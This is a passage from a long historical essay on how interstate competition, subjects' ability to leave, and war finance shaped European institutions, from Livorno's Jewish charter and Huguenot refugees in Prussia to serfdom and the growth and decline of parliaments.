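The effect of selection depends on which institutions make a state strong. Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe set out a general model of this in *Anarchy as Architect*, an article in International Studies Quarterly (2024). Anarchy here means the absence of any authority above states, much as it does for Baechler. As The Intelligence Curse, a series of online essays about AI, summarizes the argument, states cannot choose freely how to organize themselves, because a form of society that is technically possible may be too weak to survive conflict with its rivals. A new technology changes both which forms are possible and how strong a state must be to survive, so it can leave people better or worse off, whatever they would have chosen.

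In an invented example, a state survives only if its strength is within 2 points of the strongest form available. A republic has a strength of 10 and a welfare of 7, a monarchy based on serfdom scores 9 and 3, and a peaceful commune scores 5 and 9. Competition eliminates the commune but doesn't determine whether people live under the republic or the monarchy. A new weapon then makes possible a warrior aristocracy with a strength of 14 and a welfare of 2. Neither the republic nor the monarchy can survive, and people end up worse off, even if the same weapon would have raised the commune's welfare to 10. If the weapon had instead suited a republic of armed citizens, with a strength of 14 and a welfare of 8, the same competition would have made people better off.

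MacInnes and his co-authors illustrate this with bronze and iron. Bronze weapons were very effective, but the metal was scarce, so a ruler could equip only a small elite of chariot warriors. These men dominated the battlefield, and power became centralized. Once smiths learned to work iron, a state could arm much of its population. Mass infantry replaced the chariot elite, and power became more dispersed. According to The Intelligence Curse, the historical record shows that economic inequality fell.

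The contrast is useful but too simple. Around the eastern Mediterranean, iron became common after many Bronze Age palace states had already collapsed, so their collapse may explain much of the dispersal of power. Assyria later equipped large armies with iron and used them to conquer its neighbours and deport their people. Cheap weapons make ordinary men more useful to a ruler, but whether the men gain from this depends on whether they can refuse to fight for him, so the conditions for bargaining still matter.

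Under selection, some states can also put off the choice. In a 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Dafoe gave the example of Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who brought gun-making under central control and let military technology lapse for about two centuries. He overstates how far guns disappeared, since villagers kept many for shooting boar and deer, but Japan did fall far behind Europe in weaponry. The sea protected it until 1853, when Commodore Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships and demonstrated his cannon. The shogunate fell within fifteen years, and its successors set out to learn everything they could about Western industry. So a state may keep an uncompetitive form for a long time if nobody can reach it, and a failure to find selection over fifty or a hundred years doesn't show that selection never operates.

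Rulers can also change course before anyone defeats them. A ruler who sees a neighbour lose a war may reform his own army or treasury to avoid the same fate. Dafoe compares this to the wind tunnel, which lets engineers discard a bad wing without crashing an aeroplane. Selection is therefore hard to measure for the same reason that exit is. If the threat works, historians will find a reform but no conquest, and will have to show that fear of a rival motivated the reform.

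None of this implies that selection favours free states. Spruyt (1994) argued in *Institutional selection in international relations* that territorial states beat other kinds of political organization partly because their rulers could standardize weights and measures and run a more rational economy, which gave them a greater capacity for war. Both absolute monarchs and parliaments can have this kind of state capacity.

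Moore, in *Revenue, State Formation and Quality of Governance*, sets out the more hopeful proposition that rulers' dependence on taxes, the growth of representative government and a state's strength in war reinforced one another. On this account, a king who needed taxes had to accept an assembly, the assembly helped him raise more money, and the money helped his state survive. Bargaining would then produce limited governments, and selection among states would preserve them. But this requires a ruler to gain more in revenue than he loses by giving up the power to seize men and goods at will. That might be true in a rich trading country but not in a poor one whose main resource was peasants.

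### The conditions together

Exit depends on the first five conditions below. Bargaining depends mainly on the first two, but a subject can get better terms if rivals would take him in. Selection depends on the last condition.

- The people concerned are valuable to the ruler, because they pay taxes, lend, fight or invent. He has no reason to bid for people he would be happy to lose.
- They can leave or refuse. Enslaved workers on the sugar islands were valuable but could seldom do either.
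- Rival rulers will take them, and will treat them better than the ruler they are leaving. An open border with a worse tyrant on the other side is no threat to anyone.
- Rulers do not collude. Treaties to return fugitives are the clearest sign that they do, and so are privileges that disappear from border regions after neighbouring rulers agree on a frontier.
- Rulers look far enough ahead to prefer a steady income to one large seizure. Patient rulers also make better partners in a cartel, so this condition helps subjects only if the previous one holds.
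- Freedom makes the state stronger. If it does not, exit and bargaining may still protect people for a while, but only until a harsher and stronger neighbour conquers them.

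## Did European rulers compete for merchants, refugees and settlers?

European rulers did compete for one another's subjects, and they put many of their offers in writing. A charter of privileges lists what a prince would give up to attract merchants, weavers or farmers, so these charters are about the most direct evidence that people's ability to leave mattered to rulers. They also show that rulers were selective about whom they tried to attract.

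### Farmers east of the Elbe

In the twelfth century, lords with thinly settled land east of the river Elbe began to recruit farmers from the crowded west. In 1143 Count Adolf II of Holstein, who had taken the district of Wagria from its Slavic inhabitants, sent messengers to Flanders, Holland, Westphalia and Frisia to offer land to anyone short of it. Later lords usually worked through a contractor, the *locator*, who gathered the settlers and laid out the village in return for a larger farm and the office of village judge. Settlers paid no rent for the first few years, or for up to twenty where they had to clear forest, and a fixed rent after that. They could leave their farms to their heirs. Many new towns received a version of Magdeburg law, which gave citizens their own court.

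Slavic princes in Silesia, Bohemia and Poland made similar offers to Germans, and many later put native villages under "German law" too. A privilege meant for newcomers could therefore spread to existing residents. But by 1600 lords had turned many of the settlers' descendants into serfs.

### Merchants and scholars

Ferdinando I de' Medici, the grand duke of Tuscany, wanted to turn the small port of Livorno into a rival of Genoa and Venice. In 1593 he issued a charter, *Documento che invita i mercanti ebrei a stabilirsi in Livorno e Pisa*, inviting merchants of every nation to settle there and in Pisa, but most of its clauses were meant for Jews. For 25 years they would pay no taxes except customs duties. They could build synagogues, buy property and study for doctorates, and they did not have to billet soldiers or wear the badge that marked Jews elsewhere. He also promised a fund of 100,000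 scudi to lend to merchants who needed cash to get their goods off the ships.

For the Portuguese, the most valuable clause was probably protection from any inquisition, even if they had lived abroad as Christians. Portugal had forced its Jews to be baptised in 1497, and its Inquisition could have their descendants burned for practising Judaism. Ferdinando cited Venice and Ferrara as precedents for letting Jews worship, and Ancona, Rome and Bologna for letting them employ Christian servants.

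He also tried to make his promise believable. The privileges would renew automatically for another 25 years unless he gave five years' notice, though he reserved the right to give notice if a pope asked him to. The merchants could use those five years to collect their debts, sell their houses and hire ships at the usual price. No court could have made him honour this, but his successors renewed the privileges for about two centuries. The Jewish population of Livorno grew from little more than a hundred in 1601 to over 2,000 in the 1690s. Sephardic Genealogy's *Livorno (Tuscany)* credits the charter with winning Tuscany a share of the Mediterranean trade that Genoa and Venice had dominated, though low duties and the arrival of English and Dutch ships must have helped.

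Ferdinando gave little to anyone else. He exempted the newcomers from the rules that bound the Jews of Florence and Siena, whom his family had confined to ghettos, but he left those rules in place. Another clause guaranteed that the merchants' slaves could not gain freedom.

Amsterdam attracted Portuguese Jews from the 1590s without any such charter. The city's regulation of 1616 mostly listed what they must not do, such as attack Christianity or convert Christians. They could buy citizenship but not pass it on to their children, and in 1632 the city barred them from most guild trades. Even so, they worshipped openly, and in 1675 they opened one of the largest synagogues in Europe.

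In Hamburg the Lutheran clergy wanted the Portuguese Jews expelled, but the senate valued their trade with Spain and Portugal. In 1612 it let them stay in return for 1,000 marks a year, but did not allow them a synagogue. Soon afterwards Christian IV of Denmark invited them to Glückstadt, a port he had founded down the Elbe to take Hamburg's trade. When Hamburg demanded much larger payments in 1697, many of the richest families left for Amsterdam or for Altona, a Danish town just outside the city. Hamburg lost them much as the count of Savoy lost the Alpine trade, by overcharging people who could go elsewhere.

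Scholars also moved between employers. *The Academic Market and the Rise of Universities in Medieval and Early Modern Europe* (David de la Croix and colleagues, 2023) tracks the careers of thousands of university scholars between 1000 and 1800 and scores their ability. It finds that scholars gathered at the best universities, and that the most able moved farthest and cared most about a university's quality. This pattern supports Mokyr's claim that Europe had a common market for ideas, but it does not show that princes tolerated unwelcome opinions to attract scholars, because good salaries and colleagues would have produced the same pattern.

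### The Huguenots in Prussia

In October 1685 Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had protected France's Calvinists, the Huguenots, since 1598. Within three weeks Frederick William, ruler of Brandenburg and Prussia, offered them refuge in the *Edict of Potsdam*. His agents in Amsterdam, Frankfurt and Cologne would arrange their journey, and the refugees could bring in their goods duty-free. Anyone who took over a ruined house would own it outright, receive free timber and lime, and for six years pay no tax except the excise. Anyone who built a new house on an empty plot would get the tax exemption for ten years. The refugees could enter the crafts without a fee, keep French pastors and elect their own arbitrators. Frederick William expressly excluded Catholics from the offer.

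Frederick William, the elector of Brandenburg, was a Calvinist, so he had religious reasons to help the Huguenots. He also wanted taxpayers and soldiers, because war and plague had emptied his towns. The economist Erik Hornung (2014) recounts in *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology* that the elector turned away unskilled Huguenots from February 1686. About 200,000 people fled France, and 16,000 to 20,000 of them came to Brandenburg-Prussia. The rich mostly preferred England and the Netherlands.

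Hornung tested whether the refugees made Prussian industry more productive in the long run. He matched the refugee lists of 1700, which record where each family lived, to a survey of all 750 textile manufactories in Prussia in 1802. For most of these he knew the value of output and materials and the number of workers and looms, so he could compare firms that used the same inputs. Where Huguenots had made up one percentage point more of a town's population, a firm produced about 1.5 per cent more. Huguenots averaged 5.8 per cent of the population in the towns that took them in, which corresponds to about 9 per cent more output.

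Refugees who are free to choose tend to pick prosperous towns, and those towns might have had better workshops in 1802 anyway. Frederick William had promised the Huguenots a free choice of town, but his officials steered them to towns that had lost many people in the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648). Hornung therefore used each town's wartime losses to predict its Huguenot share, and tested whether the predicted share explained output in 1802. The method works only if the losses had no other effect on textile output 150 years later. He argues that the losses often came from plague rather than fighting, and he finds no clear link between a town's losses and its earlier size, roads or markets.

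Using his best figures for wartime losses, which cover 71 towns, he estimates that output was 1.7 per cent higher for each additional percentage point of Huguenots in a town's population. With cruder figures, the estimate is about 3.4 per cent. Neither estimate is precise, because wartime losses only weakly predict where Huguenots settled. The F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, is between 3.7 and 5.7, when it should be at least 10. A comparison with other industries is more convincing. Among 694 manufactories outside textiles, Huguenot settlement made no clear difference except in soap, which the refugees had made for washing wool. If officials had simply sent Huguenots to promising towns, other industries there should have done better too.

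The gains came slowly. Many early Huguenot manufactories made luxuries that few Prussians could afford, and they closed when their subsidies ran out. But their contracts often required them to train local apprentices, who kept the skills. Frederick William died in 1688, so he can hardly have been responding to productivity gains that appear in data from 1802. Hornung's study shows that a state could profit from taking in its rival's refugees, but it doesn't show that the prospect of losing people restrained the rival.

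### Catherine the Great's colonists

In July 1763, soon after the Seven Years' War had impoverished much of Germany, Catherine the Great invited foreigners to Russia on even better terms. The *Manifesto Issued by Empress Catherine II of Russia* exempted families who settled empty land from taxes for 30 years, and settlers in St Petersburg, Moscow or the Baltic towns for five. The translation in Volga Germans' *The Manifesto* includes a ten-year exemption for settlers in other towns. Catherine also promised travel money, interest-free loans, free worship, self-government in the colonies and exemption from conscription. Colonists could leave if they paid a fifth of what they had gained in Russia, or a tenth after five years.

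Catherine needed foreigners partly because serfdom kept Russian peasants from moving to the empty land, as the Presidential Library's *Catherine II signed the Manifesto on permit for foreigners to settle* explains. She offered freedom to Germans rather than freeing her peasants, and she let foreigners who built factories buy serfs to work in them. In terms of the exit formula, she demanded less from people who could go elsewhere than from people who could not.

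Other rulers feared Catherine's offer and tried to suppress it. Bavaria, Prussia, Saxony and Sweden banned the manifesto's publication, as Erokhina and Litzenberger (2020) show in *German Colonists in the Migration Policy of the Russian Autocracy*. Austria, which was recruiting settlers itself, punished offenders with five years of prison and penal labour. Private recruiters earned a fee for each colonist and ignored the bans. By 1768 more than 25,000 Germans had come to Russia, according to the Kansas Historical Society's *Germans from Russia in Kansas*. Russian officials then pressed most of them to settle on the Volga, although Catherine had promised them a free choice. In 1769 only 4,560 houses were ready there for 6,433 families.

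Catherine had extended the privileges to the colonists' descendants, but her successors revoked them. The government ended the colonists' special status and self-government in 1871 and made them liable to conscription in 1874. Many Mennonites, whose faith forbids them to fight, emigrated to the Americas. In 1875 the government let those who remained serve in workshops, fire brigades and forests instead of in the army. The emigration probably won this concession, but those who stayed did not recover the exemption Catherine had promised.

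### Expulsions despite rivals

Spain drove out far more people than any of these charters attracted. In 1492 Ferdinand and Isabella gave the country's Jews four months to convert or leave, and forbade them to take gold, silver or coin. Many crossed into Portugal, where the king charged them for entry and his successor soon forced them to accept baptism. The Ottoman Empire, which Jones called a "plunder machine", took in many others.

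Between 1609 and 1614 Philip III expelled about 300,000 Moriscos, the descendants of Muslims whom earlier rulers had forced to become Christians. Landlords in Valencia protested that they would lose their tenants, and the king compensated them partly with the Moriscos' property. Most of the exiles went to North Africa, since few Christian rulers wanted them. Rivalry also gave Philip a motive, because his advisers feared that the Moriscos would help a Moroccan or Ottoman invasion. A foreign threat can therefore lead a ruler to see a minority as the enemy's allies, even though it also makes subjects valuable as soldiers and taxpayers.

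When Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes, he expected the only Huguenots to leave France to be debtors and people without property or skills. In the text of the revocation reproduced by Fordham University, he reasoned that conversions to Catholicism had made the edict pointless. When other Huguenots left too, he punished attempts to flee with life imprisonment, slavery or death. Most Huguenots, probably more than half a million, stayed and had to practise their religion in secret. Rivals on almost every side of France were eager to have its craftsmen, but no French king gave Protestants legal status again until 1787.

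Louis XIV's grandfather, Henry IV, had issued the Edict of Nantes as a "perpetual and irrevocable" law, a phrase that appears in the title of an English translation of the revocation listed by the Grub Street Project. Rival rulers could not make a king keep such a promise, though they could offer refuge to some of the victims when he broke it.

### Why lords tied down scarce peasants

Lords in Poland, Russia and much of eastern Germany also lacked workers, and many responded by forbidding peasants to leave. Historians call this the second serfdom, because it spread in the east from the late fifteenth century, when serfdom had largely disappeared in the west. A Polish law of 1496 let only one peasant a year leave each village. Russia's law code of 1649 removed the time limit on recovering runaway peasants.

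In the economist Evsey Domar's 1970 account, competition between states helped to create serfdom in Russia. Domar argued that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work could never all exist together. If land is plentiful and peasants can move, they will farm for themselves, or competing landowners will have to pay them everything their labour produces. A government that wants a class of landowners living off rent must therefore stop the peasants from moving. Russia's government wanted such a class because it needed cavalrymen for its wars and could not pay enough of them from taxes. It gave them estates instead, which were worth little without peasants to work them.

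Domar's theory doesn't easily explain what happened after the Black Death. Labour became much scarcer in western Europe after 1350, yet serfdom declined, because peasants could move to vacant farms or urban workshops. Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) reviews this objection and Robert Brenner's view that the ratio of land to labour did not determine serfdom at all.

Scarcity of labour could either strengthen or weaken serfdom. Suppose a serf costs his lord 5 in food and shelter and 4 in guards, or 9 in all. If a free labourer earns 7, the lord will hire him. If a plague raises the free wage to 12, the lord will prefer serfs. But if a nearby town shelters runaways, raising the cost of guards to 8, a serf costs 13 and the lord will hire free labourers again.

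Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a fuller model in which employers combine force with pay. Scarce labour raises the price of what workers produce, which makes it more profitable to force extra effort out of them. But scarcity also gives workers better options elsewhere, which makes coercion less profitable. Whether scarcity frees workers depends on which effect is stronger. Western peasants had many towns to flee to. In the east, towns were fewer and weaker, and lords could sell grain to western Europe, so coercion was more profitable. Eastern Europe was also divided among several states, but peasants who fled across a border often found another serf-owner there.

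Frederick William followed this pattern. In 1653 he confirmed the Brandenburg nobles' power over their peasants in return for taxes to pay his army. In 1685 he offered French weavers freehold houses and tax holidays.

### Rival states or stronger states?

The charters gave particular groups better terms, but they did not establish religious freedom for everyone. The economic historians Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama attribute that freedom, which came later, to stronger states. They distinguish identity rules, which treat people according to their religion or group, from general rules, which treat everyone alike. By this definition, the Livorno charter and the Edict of Potsdam were generous identity rules. Johnson and Koyama argue that weak states needed religion as an easy source of legitimacy. According to the summary of their argument in the online magazine Cato Unbound, states that could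 tax and enforce the law themselves had less need of religious unity.

The historian Hans Eicholz objected in Cato Unbound's *Realizing Religious Liberty* (2019) that they had described the change without explaining it. He argued that competition among princes, churches, cities and states pushed rulers towards toleration, and gave the example of Hamburg, where the senate welcomed Jews because of trade. In a later contribution to Cato Unbound, he traced general rules to merchants and cities. In 1254 a league of Rhineland cities promised the same protection to great and small, clergy and laymen, Christians and Jews.

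In Cato Unbound's *Competition Among States Wasn't Sufficient for Religious Liberty* (2019), Johnson and Koyama replied that political division alone achieves little. India was also divided after the Mughal Empire declined, but without the same result. They argued that Europe differed because its rival states competed to build up their capacity to tax and govern, which was partly why Prussia welcomed the Huguenots. They also doubted that cities had led the way. In Cato Unbound's *Were European Cities Responsible for Liberalism?*, they noted that most medieval towns made outsiders pay or qualify for citizenship, and that it is unclear how well these towns protected religious minorities.

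Both sides could be right, since competition could give rulers a motive for toleration and state capacity could give them the means. But France is hard for either side to explain. In 1685 Louis XIV ruled one of the strongest states in Europe and had rivals eager to take his subjects, yet he outlawed Protestantism. Johnson and Koyama can answer that they meant states that were constrained as well as strong. They contrast the Ottoman sultan, who could seize any subject's property, with the Dutch Republic, which collected 26 times as much tax per head in 1700. If constraint is essential, they also have to explain why rulers who were building up armies and treasuries accepted limits on their power.

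## Did the cost of war force European rulers to share power?

The most common explanation for Europe's parliaments is that rulers had to bargain for the money to fight their wars. There is good evidence that wars helped create town councils and parliaments. But across much of Europe, rulers stopped calling parliaments in the centuries when war cost the most.

### From crown lands to parliaments

A medieval king lived mainly on the income from his own estates. He could tax the people who lived there, but his vassals held much of the rest of the kingdom, and only they could tax their own people. A king who wanted an expensive war had to call his lords and bishops together and ask for a one-off grant, as van Zanden, Buringh and Bosker (2012) describe in *The rise and decline of European parliaments, 1188–1789*. Once towns had grown rich and begun to govern themselves, kings summoned townsmen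 too, which turned the council into a parliament by the paper's definition.

Some historians date the first parliament to 1188, in the Spanish kingdom of León. Alfonso IX, who had just inherited the throne, promised the bishops, nobles and elected townsmen that he would not make war, peace or treaties without their counsel. The towns also paid him not to debase the coinage for seven years, after which he had to bargain again.

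War then became far more expensive. Cannon could destroy in hours a castle that had once withstood a year's siege, so engineers designed thick earthworks faced with brick, which attackers had to besiege one by one. Rulers also began to keep trained soldiers in peacetime. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) reports that the major European powers together took in 214 tons of silver in 1500 and 4,400 tons in 1780. Governments regularly spent 80 per cent or more of their money on the military, and no king could cover the growing expense with income from his own estates.

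Rulers needed loans as well as taxes because soldiers expected their pay long before the taxes came in. Merchants who could lend to a ruler had reason to ask for access to his accounts, a say in his spending, and a vote on taxes.

The German city of Dortmund went through most of this sequence in twelve years. A 20-month siege in 1388 and 1389 left it deep in debt. The city levied special taxes on wealth in 1393, 1395 and 1396, and the citizens revolted. To appease them, the council admitted six of their representatives in 1400. Taxes stayed high after the emergency, and the city spent some of the money renovating its churches and building a tower.

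### England from 1640 to 1694

In 1629 Charles I of England dismissed Parliament and set out to rule without it. He could do this because he made peace with France and Spain and found income that didn't need Parliament's approval. The most lucrative source was ship money, an old levy on ports for naval defence, which he extended to inland counties in 1635. It brought in about £200,000 a year. When a landowner named John Hampden refused to pay, the judges sided with the king by seven to five.

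Then Charles tried to impose a new prayer book on Scotland, which he also ruled, and the Scots raised an army. They occupied Newcastle in August 1640 and made him promise them £850 a day until the two sides reached a settlement. He had to call Parliament to find the money. Lenders still hesitated, because he might dissolve Parliament before it had voted the taxes to repay them. So in May 1641 he accepted an act that stopped him from dissolving it without its consent.

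Civil war broke out the following year. Parliament won partly by taxing the country much more heavily than Charles had, with an excise on everyday goods such as beer and regular assessments on property. But the army these taxes funded then turned against Parliament. Soldiers purged the House of Commons in 1648, and Oliver Cromwell used them to expel the remaining members in 1653.

When the monarchy returned in 1660, Parliament granted Charles II customs and excise duties for life. At first these did not cover his costs, and in 1672, as he prepared to attack the Dutch, he suspended payment on more than £1 million that he owed to London bankers. But his revenue later grew with trade, and Louis XIV of France secretly paid him a subsidy, so he called no Parliament in his last four years. Rivalry between states weakened Parliament in this case, because Louis found it worthwhile to pay Charles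 so that he would not need its money. In 1685 Parliament granted James II revenue for life too. It came to almost £2 million a year, enough to maintain a much larger peacetime army, and he ruled without Parliament from that November.

William of Orange, who commanded the Dutch armies, invaded England in 1688 largely to bring it into his war against Louis XIV. That war cost about £5.5 million a year, nearly three times James's revenue. This time Parliament granted the king the customs for only four years, appointed commissioners to examine his accounts, and voted money for the army one year at a time. In 1693 William vetoed a bill that required an election at least every three years, but in December 1694, still at war and short of money, he accepted the requirement.

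Earlier that year, investors had lent him £1.2 million at 8 per cent through the new Bank of England, subscribing the whole sum within two weeks. Parliament pledged duties on shipping and drink to pay the interest, and it forbade the Bank to lend to the Crown without Parliament's approval.

The English case partly supports the bargaining argument. Foreign rivalry drove the concessions of the 1690s, but the threat in 1640 came from Charles I's own Scottish subjects. Each time, the king's need for money gave Parliament power. Before 1689, Parliament always lost that power again, either because the king had secured a dependable income or because Parliament's own army had taken over.

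Cheap credit also took longer to arrive than the usual story of 1688 implies. In the University of Oxford's *Parliamentary Culture and Public Credit*, the political scientist David Stasavage points out that merchants were a small minority in Parliament. Most members were landowners, who rarely lent to the state. He argues that lenders felt safest after 1715, when the Whig party, a coalition of landowners and financiers, became dominant. Such a coalition could form because British members, unlike Dutch deputies, were not bound by instructions from the people who had chosen them, so they could trade favours. By the middle of the eighteenth century Britain was borrowing at 3 per cent.

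### Coercion, capital and older constitutions

Other rulers needed money just as badly and conceded much less. The sociologist Charles Tilly tried to explain the difference in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). Where towns were few and landlords were strong, as in Russia, rulers seized men and supplies and built a large administration to do it. Where merchants were strong, as in Venice, rulers hired soldiers and ships with money that the merchants lent or voted, and the merchants largely ran the state. England and France combined both methods. Tilly thought such states eventually prevailed because they could both raise large armies from their own populations and pay for them.

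The German historian Otto Hintze argued in the early twentieth century that the kind of war a state fought shaped its constitution. A state with open land borders needed a standing army, and a king could use that army to rule without anyone's consent. England was an island and relied on its navy, which was little use for collecting taxes inland.

Brian Downing developed this idea in *The Military Revolution and Political Change* (1992). He argued that much of western Europe had town charters, local courts and assemblies in the Middle Ages, and that these survived unless a country had to mobilize its own men and money for heavy land warfare, as France and Brandenburg-Prussia did. Some countries fought constantly without having to do this. Sweden fought for years on German soil at German expense, and received another 5 million riksdaler when the Thirty Years' War ended. The Dutch Republic had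 90,000 soldiers in 1700, when Prussia had 37,000, but it was rich enough to hire them.

Downing, then, saw war mainly as a danger to limited government. His view is compatible with the bargaining argument if the two describe different periods. A medieval king depended on knights and town militias who could stay at home, so he had to offer them privileges. His successors paid permanent armies that obeyed them, and could use those armies to take the privileges back.

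In *Birth of the Leviathan* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Ertman replied that land warfare could not explain Poland and Hungary, which had dangerous neighbours and open borders but kept powerful assemblies. He thought whether assemblies kept their power depended on how local government had been organized centuries earlier. English kings had divided the country into counties, where local landowners helped to run the courts and collect taxes. Parliament later represented those counties, so its members were used to governing together. In France and much of Germany, such local government had broken down. Assemblies there represented separate orders of clergy, nobles and townsmen, each anxious about its own privileges, and a ruler could buy off one order at the expense of the others.

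Ertman's argument suggests that an effective parliament needed a fairly strong king to begin with. Deborah Boucoyannis makes this case more directly in the University of Oxford's *Power over the most Powerful*. She argues that medieval English kings probably had more power over their subjects than any other kings in Europe, and that in the 1290s they could match the French in men and money. In her view, representation began as a duty. The king ordered communities to send people who had full authority to commit them to taxes, and he was strong enough to make even great lords attend.

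This is hard to reconcile with Koyama's view that parliaments grew out of royal weakness. A king who couldn't tax at will had a reason to call a parliament, but he also needed enough power to make his lords attend. Parliaments may have done best where the king was strong enough to assemble his subjects but too weak to tax them without asking.

### Wars, towns and credit in numbers

*Wars, Taxation and Representation* (Becker, Ferrara and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that war itself caused wider representation. It covers 2,340 German towns in every decade from 1290 to 1710, recording which wars each town was involved in, what taxes it levied and who sat on its council. Towns involved in wars tended to have broader councils, but this could be because self-governing towns were more able or willing to fight.

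To separate cause from effect, Becker and colleagues used the sex of nobles' firstborn children, which is a matter of chance. If a prominent noble's first child was a girl, his relatives were more likely to dispute the inheritance and go to war. For example, Duke George of Bavaria-Landshut had no son and named his daughter Elisabeth as his heir. The duke of Bavaria-Munich refused to accept her, and a destructive two-year war followed. The economists divided the German lands into 89 squares, found the best-connected noble in each, and compared towns near a noble with a firstborn daughter to towns near one with a firstborn son.

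One additional war made citizens 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to elect their council without the local lord's interference. That is a large effect because such elections were rare, with at most about 4 per cent of towns holding them in the Bavarian example. A war also added about two members to the council and made guilds, mostly of craftsmen, 13 percentage points more likely to have seats. Towns adopted more taxes on income, wealth and inheritances, and kept them after the war.

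These results may partly reflect rulers' insecurity rather than the cost of war. A ruler whose right to inherit is in doubt needs loyalty as well as money, and he may give townsmen a vote to keep them on his side. Having a daughter first did not make revolts within towns more likely, but rulers may have given townsmen a vote precisely to prevent revolts. English evidence also suggests that insecurity mattered. Van Zanden and colleagues found that between 1307 and 1508, Parliament usually sat for 40 to 100 days a year early in a reign but for fewer than 30 after fifteen years. It met in the first year of every reign, but only about half the time in years 15 to 22.

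A ruler also needed organized towns to bargain with. In *Window of opportunity*, Cox, Dincecco and Onorato studied 37 European states and territories from 1000 to 1599. War made the founding of a parliament more likely, but only once self-governing towns had appeared. Rulers elsewhere in Eurasia also called councils of nobles, but none of these councils grew into a parliament that included townsmen.

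Van Zanden and colleagues counted how many years in each century each of 32 parliaments met. The average rose from 0.3 in the twelfth century to 36 in the sixteenth, then fell to 30 in the seventeenth and 24 in the eighteenth. The English, Dutch and Swedish parliaments met increasingly often, while those of Spain, Portugal and France declined. The frequency of war can't explain the change, because a major war was under way in about 95 per cent of years in both the sixteenth and the seventeenth century. The count also measures only how often a parliament met, and one that met every year might still have obeyed the king.

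Cities tended to be larger where parliaments had been more active. Each additional year in which parliament met during a century was associated with a city population about 0.2 per cent larger in the next, so meeting every year rather than every other year would be associated with cities about a tenth larger. Van Zanden and colleagues treat this as a correlation, since something else may have helped both parliaments and cities.

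Distance helps explain why some parliaments stayed active. In *When Distance Mattered* (2010), Stasavage compared European states between 1250 and 1750 and found that compact ones were much more likely to sustain assemblies that met often and had real powers. A deputy could ride across Flanders in a day or two, but crossing France took weeks. An assembly that meets every three years can approve a tax but can hardly supervise how the king spends it.

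Stasavage also found that city-states could borrow long-term from the thirteenth century, while larger territorial states began to do so only in the sixteenth. Territorial states with an active parliament did not, on average, get better credit than those without one. City-states had an advantage because their lenders sat on the council. In *Small States, Big Credit*, an interview with Novak and Slauter (2012), he explained that a city found it harder to borrow once craft guilds drove its merchants from power. The guild seats that Becker and colleagues count as progress in representation could therefore frighten lenders. The guilds had reason to object to the merchants' rule, because cities repaid their lenders largely by taxing goods that everyone bought, which means a council that reliably protects creditors may do so by making poorer people pay.

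Gennaioli and Voth tested whether money decided wars by comparing the revenues of the two sides in 374 battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650, the richer side won fewer than half of its battles. After 1650, it was up to three times as likely to win as the poorer side. This contrast is uncertain because only 38 of the battles in their main statistical comparison took place before 1650, and the estimates for the two periods are too imprecise to be clearly different.

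Even if money did become decisive, some states fell further behind in raising taxes. After 1650, taxes fell relative to wages in a third of the 50-year periods for states with deep internal divisions, but in only an eighth for more cohesive ones. Gennaioli and Voth suggest that rulers of divided states stopped competing because they saw little chance of winning. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (Goenaga and von Hagen-Jamar, 2016) found that rivalry by itself had no significant effect on taxes from 1815 to 1945.

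Parliaments could raise a great deal of money. Van Zanden and colleagues cite estimates by Mark Dincecco that centralizing a state's finances raised taxes per head by 20 to 25 per cent, while putting those finances under parliamentary control raised taxes per head by 59 to 65 per cent. England's taxes grew from about one and a half days' wages per person in 1500 to fifteen and a half in 1780. These estimates suggest that kings who abandoned their parliaments gave up revenue, but a king may prefer a smaller revenue that he controls to a larger one that he has to justify.

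### Kings who could do without consent

Stasavage argues in a later book that rulers sought consent when they could not monitor production, raise taxes or conscript soldiers by themselves, according to a review by the political scientist Tore Wig. After about 1450, several European kings found ways to avoid needing consent. The king of France introduced the *taille*, a tax that his own officials managed without the approval of the national assembly, the Estates General. Spanish kings received silver from the Americas. Danish kings collected a toll from ships entering the Baltic, and in 1660 the king abolished the Danish parliament.

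Even the French kings kept assemblies they found useful. Around a third of France had provincial estates, which bargained with the Crown over taxes and sometimes borrowed on its behalf, as Broadstreet's *When does local representation matter* describes. In the other provinces, royal agents collected taxes without seeking consent.

Brandenburg-Prussia is the hardest case for the bargaining argument because it began with a bargain. In 1653 Frederick William made a deal with the nobles that brought him 530,000 thalers over six years for his army. When war broke out between Sweden and Poland in 1655, he used his soldiers to collect more than the estates had agreed to. He never called a full assembly in Brandenburg again.

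Suppose a ruler needs 100 a year for war. His own lands bring in 40, his officials can collect another 20 without consent, and an assembly offers the remaining 40 in return for control of his budget. He has to accept. But if he spends the money on regiments that can force 60 out of taxpayers instead of 20, he can pay for the next year's war without the assembly. This danger gave England's Parliament good reason to pay William's army for only a year at a time.

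Prussia avoided the "fiscal paralysis" that the historians Philip Hoffman and Kathryn Norberg concluded was almost inevitable in states without strong representative institutions. Its army grew from 37,000 men in 1700 to 181,000 in 1780. When Frederick the Great conquered Silesia from Austria in the 1740s, he suppressed the province's estates, sent in salaried officials and more than doubled the tax revenue. In the Seven Years' War he extracted enough from occupied Saxony, Mecklenburg and Pomerania to pay for between a third and a half of the fighting.

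Frederick William did make a concession because he needed money, but he made it to nobles who could have obstructed him. They kept their power over their peasants long after their assembly could no longer constrain him.

Poland had the opposite problem. From 1652 a single deputy could end a session of the *sejm*, its parliament of nobles, and cancel everything it had passed. The kings of Poland needed money as badly as any ruler in Europe, but they raised hardly any. The state's revenue was half of England's in 1500 but only a twentieth in 1780. In 1717 the *sejm* limited the army to 24,000 men. By 1780 Austria had about 250,000 and Russia more than 400,000.

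The nobles had some reason to be reluctant. A model by the economic historian Jean-Laurent Rosenthal, which van Zanden and colleagues discuss, explains why a king and an assembly that share control of taxes may raise less than either could alone. Each gets only part of the benefit of winning a war, and the assembly fears that the king will turn a stronger army against it. Polish nobles could see what had happened in Brandenburg. England's Parliament could safely vote the king a great deal of money because it controlled how long he had it and what he spent it on. The *sejm* could refuse its king money but had no comparable way to grant it safely, and one deputy could block any attempt to create one.

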